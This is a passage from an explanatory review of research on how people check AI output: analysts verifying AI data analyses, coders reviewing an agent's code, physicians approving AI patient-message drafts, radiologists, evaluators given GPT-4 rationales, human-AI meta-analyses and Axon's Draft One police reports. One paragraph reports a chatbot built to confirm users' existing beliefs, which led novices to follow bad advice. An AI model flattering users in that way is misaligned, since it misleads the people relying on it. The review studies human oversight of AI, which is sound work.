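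Participants who received suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' study spent at least as long on each excerpt as people without help and passed as many comprehension checks, so they were not rubber-stamping in the usual sense. They appear to have read the text and then found the suggestion reasonable, which is a form of anchoring. Asking people to read more carefully may do little to prevent it.

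Beck and colleagues could count errors because their figures had known answers, but they could not test for anchoring because they had no group working without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues did have such a group, so they could measure how far labels moved. Without a firm answer key, though, they could not measure how often labels moved in the wrong direction.

Without an answer key, a model's measured accuracy depends on who checks it. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students reviewed the same 198 extracts from investment analysts' reports, for which a language model had identified the sources, topics and methods. One judged the output fully correct for 79 per cent of the extracts and the other for 92 per cent, so they disagreed about at least 25 of them, which a review by only one student would not have revealed.

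### How analysts check an AI's analysis

A reviewer checking an analysis has to judge a chain of steps, each of which may look reasonable. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company do this. In the scenario, an intern had asked an AI assistant a question about a dataset and wasn't sure the answer was right. The analyses came from Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran its own code. Participants could inspect the code, the assistant's plain-English explanation, the original data and the intermediate tables.

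The code ran without trouble in these tasks, and most errors came from misunderstanding the question or the data. The assistant left out everything the dataset listed under "Nivea Men" when asked for the five top-rated Nivea products. It also counted units instead of distinct products when asked how many items bought in November had been returned.

In 41 of 52 attempts, participants began by reading the explanation or the code to find out what the assistant had done. After noticing something odd, they often turned to the data to see whether the result made sense. General knowledge helped. One participant became suspicious because a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*, and another because 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot.

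Relying on the assistant's explanation could also mislead participants. In the November task, one participant looked through the original data, used the explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and accepted the wrong answer because it matched. The explanation and the answer came from the same misreading of the question, so the match was not evidence that the answer was right. To find the error, the participant would have needed to work out the expected result from the question alone.

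Participants did not need to know Python, the language of the code. Several followed the code by translating its steps into SQL, a database language they knew, but others could not follow it and felt less sure of their conclusions. Gu and colleagues studied behaviour and did not set out to estimate a catch rate. A practice task with a deliberate error had also alerted participants to possible mistakes, so they probably checked more carefully than they would on an ordinary day.

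In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who make data visualisations describe lighter checks of a language model's output in their own work. Eight looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points, and five compared summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum with the source. Only three mentioned checking against the raw data, and only two reading through the code. These checks should expose an impossible value or a missing column, but a plausible figure from the wrong quarter would pass most of them.

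*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and fewer named security vulnerabilities. Yet 11 of the 21 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

An analyst may also ask the assistant itself whether the work is right, but if the analyst has misunderstood the data, an agreeable assistant may simply confirm the misunderstanding. In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices looked for faults in machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. One version of the chatbot was much more likely to confirm what the user already believed. Participants relied on both versions about equally often, but those with the more agreeable one spent more of their time following bad advice.

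### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed reviews from the first check to the final fix. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote directly into the file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

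They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed to fix the defect as when they fixed it.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the reviewers checked the code in some way beyond running the supplied tests. The researchers categorized the reviewers' messages and test runs, which showed where each unsuccessful review went wrong.

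| What happened in the 43 unsuccessful reviews | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

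In one task, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Someone who ran only the first two tests would have seen the code pass twice and might reasonably have felt more confident in it, despite learning nothing about how it handled refunds.

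Interviews support this explanation. One participant ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. But a participant who caught a defect had noticed that the supplied example didn't test one of the requirements, and wrote a test for it.

The participants were actively checking and had everything they needed to find the defect, but many did not work out which test could prove the code wrong. This differs from the skipped, impossible and inattentive reviews described earlier. Skill seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill. Success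 ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the overall 39 per cent largely reflects the mix of tasks.

Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when reviewers fixed it and 3.49 when they did not. They were useful mainly for comparing one person's reviews with each other, since reviewers who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

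Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes against 5.8 where they failed. Success may explain some of the extra time, because participants who found a defect then had to repair it. They typed for a smaller share of the time on successful tasks, which fits with pausing to read and think. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones, which is discouraging for detecting rubber-stamping with sensors.

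Participants improved after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, although the share of tasks they checked did not rise. More of their checks addressed the specific requirements, and they were better at recognising what the check results meant. Everyone saw their task results, so the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

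An obvious failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after one with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Applying the results to everyday work

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a pipeline an organisation had judged fit for use. In the emissions study, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Gu and colleagues' participants encountered an error in 39 of 52 attempts, and the coding agent's first attempt was faulty in four of six tasks. Where errors are rare, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, and the break-even condition is much harder to meet.

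At the average times that Beck and colleagues report, a participant finished the ten tables in about nine minutes, too soon for most of the decline that vigilance researchers have measured to set in. A clerk with 9,300 repair requests would work for days, and Beck and colleagues warn that having to type corrections might become more of a burden over a longer session.

Most of the reviewers were also unfamiliar with the material. Crowdworkers do not know what a company's emissions were last year, and even the professionals in Gu and colleagues' study were working with datasets they had never seen. An experienced clerk may remember that an office rarely reports more than 200 repairs. Such familiarity could make professionals better at catching errors than these results suggest, especially errors of definition. But experts can become complacent too, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether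 they would resist a model's suggestions any better than crowdworkers did.

Little depended on the answers. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking. Real consequences might make people check more, but work with real consequences usually comes with deadlines, and people the same researchers interviewed in preliminary work said they checked less when they were in a hurry.

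## Simulations in which professionals approve AI drafts

Many doctors now check AI drafts at work, and they know far more about their patients' complaints than a crowdworker knows about a company's emissions. American patients can write to their doctor through a secure website called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it or sends it as is.

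### Twenty doctors and four wrong replies

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. The physicians came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers checked whether each physician's edits had removed the errors before the message was "sent".

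Two of the drafts contained false information, with a misspelt medicine name in one and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination in the other. The remaining two left out urgent information. One did not address signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

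Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician fixed all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 13 left the error in each draft, another four to eight must have edited it without correcting the error. A clinic that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted them as careful reviewers.

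In a survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. Only one person had fixed every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a message containing an error. Most of the drafts were fine, so reviewers had little reason to suspect errors they hadn't noticed. Asking reviewers how good the drafts are therefore won't reveal how many errors they let through.

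Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most drafts were sound. That probably explains only part of the result, because more than one draft in five was wrong, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed only 19 per cent of targets even when targets appeared in just one display in ten. Medical Economics lists other possible explanations, including that physicians fail to consider other diagnoses once the draft has offered a plausible one. This fits the ketoacidosis case well, since stomach viruses are common in children.

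### How far the result can be trusted

Twenty physicians is a small sample. If 13 of them miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. Four errors is an even smaller sample of a model's possible mistakes, and the type of error matters a lot, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. The catch rate elsewhere may well differ from one-third. But even a 40 per cent miss rate is too high for a clinic that counts on its doctors to catch nearly everything.

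The simulation also involved no real patients. Physicians might check drafts more carefully when a real child could die, or less carefully when the waiting room is full. This limitation is common in the field. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Clinicians in live clinics can also ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that clinicians at one New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of them. If clinicians mostly discard the bad drafts, the simulation overstates how many errors reach patients.

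The most serious gap is that no control group wrote replies unaided. Some physicians might have overlooked the ketoacidosis without a draft, so the experiment can't show how many of the dangerous replies the AI drafts caused. It does show how often physicians removed an error already in the draft, which is what a clinic needs to know if it relies on review as a safeguard. To decide whether to introduce drafts at all, the clinic would also need to know how often doctors make such errors on their own.

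Research on mammograms comes closer to answering that question. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified without it.

The same paper describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which tested whether experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with an AI suggesting a rating for each. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than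 half of these cases wrong.

### Radiologists looking for errors in whole reports

A suggested rating is a single value, more like a pre-annotation than a draft. Radiologists have done much better in studies that gave them whole reports and asked them to find the errors.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 per cent of the errors and less senior doctors caught 80 per cent. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report, which is enough time to proofread the text but leaves little to study a scan.

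In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read chest and abdomen reports, some of which contained up to seven planted errors. They did not know which reports had errors or how many. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading, so they must have missed at least about a sixth of the planted errors. They made only three false corrections in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

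These results look far better than those of Biro and colleagues' physicians, but the radiologists only had to find mistakes, while the physicians had to notice them while answering patients. The errors also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap. Still, a specialist who catches 85 per cent of errors when proofreading may catch fewer when approving drafts at the end of a clinic.

A total catch rate can also hide a difference between false statements and omissions. Of the 1,582 errors that the *RadMatch* radiologists logged, 57 per cent were wrongly added findings and only 9 per cent were omissions, so the totals mostly describe how people deal with additions. These shares don't give a catch rate for either kind, because they depend on how many of each the researchers planted.

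Real AI drafts may omit findings more often than they invent them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which readers judged that a finding was missing in 18.5 per cent of ratings of AI reports and that a false finding was present in about 11 per cent. The rates for radiologists' reports were similar, at 17.8 and about 10 per cent. If AI drafts do omit more than they invent, a test made up mainly of false additions will provide little evidence about the more common error.

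The two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. *RadMatch* used planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 per cent of the additions insignificant. Extra findings are often harmless, so a reviewer with a high overall catch rate may still let through the errors that matter most, such as a missed case of ketoacidosis.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

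The housing agency's clerk checks an extracted figure by comparing one cell in a table with one number in a PDF. She can't check a sentence in the draft report that way. For example, "Waits fell because the new contractor cleared the backlog" contains three claims: that waits fell, that the backlog has gone and that the contractor was responsible. The waiting times are in one table and the unfinished repairs in another. The claim about the contractor may not be in any table, so someone who knows the history has to judge it.

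The sentence also reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Misread digits and impossible dates sometimes look odd, but a language model can write a false explanation as fluently as a true one, so readers who judge the data by the quality of the writing get no warning.

An omission is even harder to catch, because nothing on the page is wrong. Suppose three of the forty offices sent in no figures this quarter and the draft doesn't mention it. A reviewer can check every sentence against its table, find that they all match, and approve a misleading report. To notice the gap, she has to work out from the list of offices what the draft should contain.

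A full review therefore has to check for both false additions and omissions. To find additions, the reviewer compares each statement in the draft with the sources, so the work grows with the length of the draft. Finding omissions requires reading all the sources, which may be forty PDFs for a two-page summary, and deciding which of the missing facts matter. Linking each sentence to its source would speed up only the check for additions, since a missing sentence has no link.

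In the ketoacidosis case, the draft's advice might be right for a child with a stomach virus. A physician can find the error only by going back to the message and working out what might be wrong with the child, which is much of the effort the draft was supposed to save. If she reads the draft first, she also starts with a stomach virus in mind.

Such gaps seem to be common in practice. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context. One of the researchers said that AI can sound like a doctor without thinking like one.

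The argument that reviewers miss omissions more often than visible errors is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed all four errors at about the same rate, including the misspelt medicine, which was visible in the text. But the experiment had only two errors of each kind, so it could hardly have detected a difference. Skitka's flight simulations offer some indirect support, because teaching people about automation errors helped them with wrong instructions but not with missing ones.

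### When the AI gives its reasons

Developers often add a written explanation to an AI recommendation to help reviewers judge it. But the explanation is also fluently written, and it may persuade reviewers without helping them check the recommendation.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* with 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and 156 students or recent graduates. The team worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful ventures. The evaluators screened 48 real proposals on health equity and decided whether to pass each one to the next round or reject it, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal.

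Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators could always read the proposal. Three of the five criteria were largely factual, such as whether the venture had a working prototype. The other two called for judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to send to an outside reviewer.

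| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement when working alone | With recommendation only | With recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject, any reason | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on criteria of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Showing evaluators GPT-4's recommendation without a rationale raised their agreement with it by 19 percentage points. Adding a rationale raised agreement by only 2 more points overall, and by about 5 when GPT-4 recommended rejection. The abstract of a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), describes evaluators with AI as "19% more likely" to agree with it. This presumably means percentage points, since a rise from 54 to 73 per cent is a relative increase of about a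 third.

The rationale had its clearest effect on rejections that depended on judgement, where it added 12 points. It made no significant difference on factual criteria. This may be because people can check a factual reason against the proposal but have little to check an opinion against. For example, when GPT-4 writes that a venture has no prototype, an evaluator can look for one. The AI influenced experts and non-experts to a broadly similar degree.

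Mouse-click data offer some support for this explanation. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. But this is a correlation, and evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for support for their view.

### Whether people agreed with wrong advice

More agreement with the AI helps if its advice is right, and outside judges' ratings suggest that some of it was. In Lane and colleagues' supplementary analysis, evaluators who saw only the recommendation selected higher-quality proposals than either those who worked alone or those who also saw a rationale. According to the later version's abstract, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but adding a rationale still did not improve quality over the recommendation alone.

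Evaluators who saw a rationale were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the research, in which rationales led evaluators to follow rejections disproportionately, "substantially increasing false negatives". The false negatives were rejected proposals that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced.

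What counts as wrong is less clear-cut here than in Biro and colleagues' experiment, because a panel's opinion of a proposal is not a fact like the name of a medicine. The results also depend on the pass mark for GPT-4's scores on each criterion. The researchers set it at 75 per cent because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. With a lower pass mark, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections, and its advice would probably have caused fewer good proposals to fail. Evaluators working alone passed 68 per cent of proposals, while those who saw a recommendation and rationale passed 57 per cent, so an organisation that makes its AI system stricter should expect its reviewers to become stricter too.

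Two other experiments support the doubts about explanations, though neither found that explanations increased agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment on classification tasks in which written explanations, however persuasive, did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with a prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

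*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where people looked while deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan, which suggests that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan. They accepted about as many suggestions with explanations as without them, and were no more confident in their decisions.

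## Pooled studies of people and AI working together

Experiments on AI advice differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it is hard to tell from any one of them what usually happens. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It can also test whether the size of the effect varies between kinds of study.

Experiments may measure performance in different ways, such as correct answers, minutes or ratings of quality. To put the results on a common scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within the groups. Hedges' g is this ratio with a slight correction for small samples. If people average 70 points without AI and 75 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

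### Better than the person, or better than both

Pooled studies of people working with AI make two main comparisons. "Human augmentation" means that a person with AI does better than a person alone, and "human-AI synergy" means that the pair also does better than the AI alone.

In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. People were 14 points more accurate with the AI than without it, but still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

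Which comparison matters depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If the housing agency's clerk will label the repair requests anyway, the agency needs to know whether the AI helps her. If the AI will label them anyway, the agency needs to know whether she improves on its labels, which it can't learn by comparing their combined work with the clerk's alone.

### What 106 experiments found

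The hotel experiment is one of 106 that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so they yielded 370 effect sizes. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to how review works.

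On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), even though people still did much better with the AI's help than without it. The −0.54 figure is the most relevant one for an organisation considering adding a reviewer to a system that already outperforms its staff.

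Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The researchers who ran the hotel experiment also ran one with bird photographs, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two tasks differ in other ways. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, reviewed 44 articles about experts and concluded that people and AI together outperform either alone only when both perform at similar, high levels. If so, a reviewer may contribute less as the AI becomes better at the task than the reviewer.

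The results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produced open-ended work such as text or images, they did slightly better together (g = 0.19). With only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

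Marking a repair as urgent is a decision task and drafting the quarterly report is a creation task, so people may well add more at the agency's drafting stage, at least to the quality of the text. But a well-written report can still leave out three offices, and a score for overall quality doesn't measure whether the reviewer noticed the omission.

The studies' results also differed very widely. Chance accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the synergy results, so an organisation can't expect its own result to be near the average of −0.23. It would also have to know beforehand whether its staff or its AI performed better, which the researchers knew only because they had tested both.

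### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of those papers were in the earlier review.

| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 review, mostly older AI | 2026 update, generative AI |
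|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. These overlap in both rows, so the table does not show that the loss has grown, though it suggests that better AI has not eliminated it.

The −0.35 estimate is based on much less evidence than the 0.53 estimate, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20. The benefit over people alone may be inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2024 review found the same pattern. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that organisations have since replaced.

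Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. The newer finding gives some support for having people do the parts they are better at rather than check everything the AI does. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test in future experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

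*AutoAnalysis* is also an AI-assisted data pipeline with human review. AI agents searched for studies, screened 15,495 records, decided which papers to include and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on a different company's model, also checked 30 papers per step. It disagreed with 17 per cent of the inclusion decisions, in cases where it could not open the full text.

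The second agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its 30 papers. Even if it never misses an error, a clean sample of 30 is compatible with errors in almost 10 per cent of the 420 papers, or about 40. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes, so both agents could miss the same error, as two clerks can. The main results closely match those of the earlier review, whose data people collected, which provides some reassurance.

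### When the advice is wrong

A pooled accuracy score combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, while reviews of automation bias focus on cases where the AI was wrong.

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies, focusing on software that advises clinicians. They pooled four healthcare studies and found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone get 20 of 100 cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

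Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect on radiologists' accuracy than this 26 per cent, but they compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Right suggestions help people, so accuracy differs more between right and wrong suggestions than between no suggestions and wrong ones. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* also reports, from Goddard and colleagues' work, that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice between 6 and 11 per cent of the time.

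Four studies of software from before 2011 are a weak basis for predicting how people will treat a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when using a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, calls it plausible that fluent text makes this bias worse but found no study that had tested the idea directly.

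Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They did not calculate a pooled effect. They included only studies that dealt with automation bias or over-reliance, so the review can show what seems to influence the bias but not how common it is.

They found that explanations often made users more accepting of a system without improving their decisions, and that some made users more likely to accept wrong advice. Complex explanations could overload people, while very simple ones could be especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In one study, highlighting suspicious areas on mammograms helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In an experiment with mazes, however, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the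 explanation made the answer easy to check.

The meta-analyses seem to disagree with this and with each other. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. These findings could all be true, because an explanation can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at catching errors.

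Suppose the AI labels 1,000 repair requests and gets 900 right. Without explanations, reviewers keep 810 of the right labels and fix 50 of the wrong ones, which leaves 860 right. With explanations, they trust the AI more, so they keep 855 of the right labels but fix only 30 of the wrong ones, which leaves 885 right. The explanations improve the final labels, although reviewers catch 30 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 50 per cent. Both totals are lower than the 900 correct labels the agency would have had without any review.

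### Does more checking help?

Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about verification effort, meaning how thoroughly people check a recommendation. They rely heavily on *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and telling people that the AI could make errors led them to check more. But the thorough checkers may have been better at choosing candidates anyway. The experiment also found that a dashboard that summarized each candidate in a single score reduced checking without making decisions worse. More checking therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, which agrees with Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that many programmers checked an agent's code without testing the part that was wrong.

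Three papers in the review found that people accepted AI advice when it matched what they already believed and were sceptical otherwise, which challenges the idea that people simply defer to machines. In one, participants who advised on teachers' contracts were more inclined to follow a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the teacher had a Dutch-sounding one. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain why some experts follow wrong advice even after rating it as poor. Both patterns probably occur. A clerk who already thinks one estate's tenants exaggerate may accept a "routine" label for their requests and question it for everyone else's, and her overall approval rate would look normal.

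### What average accuracy leaves out

The main argument for keeping a reviewer where the AI is better alone, despite the −0.54, is that average accuracy is only one purpose of review. A reviewer might slightly lower it and still be worth having because she stops rare, serious errors, supplies context that the AI lacks, or takes responsibility for the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in cases such as medical diagnosis and bail decisions, people may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided they reduce the number of rare but very harmful mistakes. The housing agency's clerk would meet that condition if she caught heating failures the AI had missed. But if she also wrongly marked a larger number of dripping taps as urgent, her review would be a failure when judged by accuracy alone.

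Pooled accuracy studies can't show how often this happens. Most of the experiments used a single measure of overall accuracy, and some tested people on as few as 15 images. If one case in 200 contained a dangerous error, about 93 per cent of 15-case sets would contain none. A meta-analysis could test the claim if the original experiments included enough of these errors and reported them separately. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend scores that weight each error by how serious its consequences are.

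Until then, the claim needs separate evidence. People tend to miss rare targets, so there is reason to doubt that a reviewer employed to catch one disaster a year will catch it.

Accuracy studies could more easily test the value of context by giving reviewers information that the AI doesn't have. A clerk at the housing agency might know that one office closed for two weeks in August, and so leave its low figure unchanged. A crowdworker judging hotel reviews has no comparable knowledge, so such experiments may underestimate what experienced staff contribute. The 2024 review also left out tasks that a person or an AI could do only with the other's help, where the case for working together is strongest.

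The case for holding people responsible for results is partly moral and partly factual. The factual claim, that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, can be tested. Emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on checking in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, and Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. But Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the factors that seem to affect the size of automation bias, so the question remains open.

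Accuracy scores cannot confirm or refute the moral claim that a person ought to answer for certain decisions, but experiments can show whether that person had a fair chance to find the error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* associates negligence with a weak form of the bias, in which people follow an automated cue without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible. On that account, a clerk who never opens the tenant's message may well be negligent. A director who approves a wrong total without access to the PDFs is in a different position, because the director could not consult the contrary evidence. Holding the director responsible would give the public someone to blame but would not make the error easier to find.

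## Records from working systems

An organisation that uses AI every day has more data than any laboratory, and the data come from people doing their own jobs with real consequences. However, it seldom has a record of the correct answers to check their decisions against. How much it can learn about its reviewers depends on what its software saves.

If the housing agency kept each office's PDF, the AI's first version of the table and the version the clerk approved, an auditor could recheck a sample of entries and count the errors the clerk fixed, the errors she missed and the correct figures she changed to wrong ones. If the agency kept only the PDFs and the approved table, the auditor could still find the errors the clerk missed but could not tell how many she had fixed.

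### Police reports without a first draft

Draft One, made by the American police technology company Axon, writes police reports from the audio of officers' body-worn cameras. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how the software transcribes a recording and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person account. The officer then edits the account and swears that it is true. Draft One does not process the video, so the officer has to supply the details of anything that happened silently.

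Axon included several features to make officers read the drafts. Each draft contains bracketed placeholders where the officer should add details, although officers can easily delete them instead. Officers also sign a statement that they reviewed the draft and made the edits needed to match their own recollection. Departments can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, that an attentive officer would remove. This is a form of seeded error, but few departments seem to want it. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

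A flying squirrel is an easy test because an officer who only skims the draft may well notice it and still miss a subtler mistake, such as a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" but appears in the draft as agreement. But a department that leaves the feature off can't identify the officers who would fail even this test. Draft One's default settings excluded arrests and felonies, but according to Stanley, Axon executives said that most agencies then using the product had it on for all incidents.

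The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using public records requests and Axon's manuals. It reported in July 2025 that the software kept neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers pasted the text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed.

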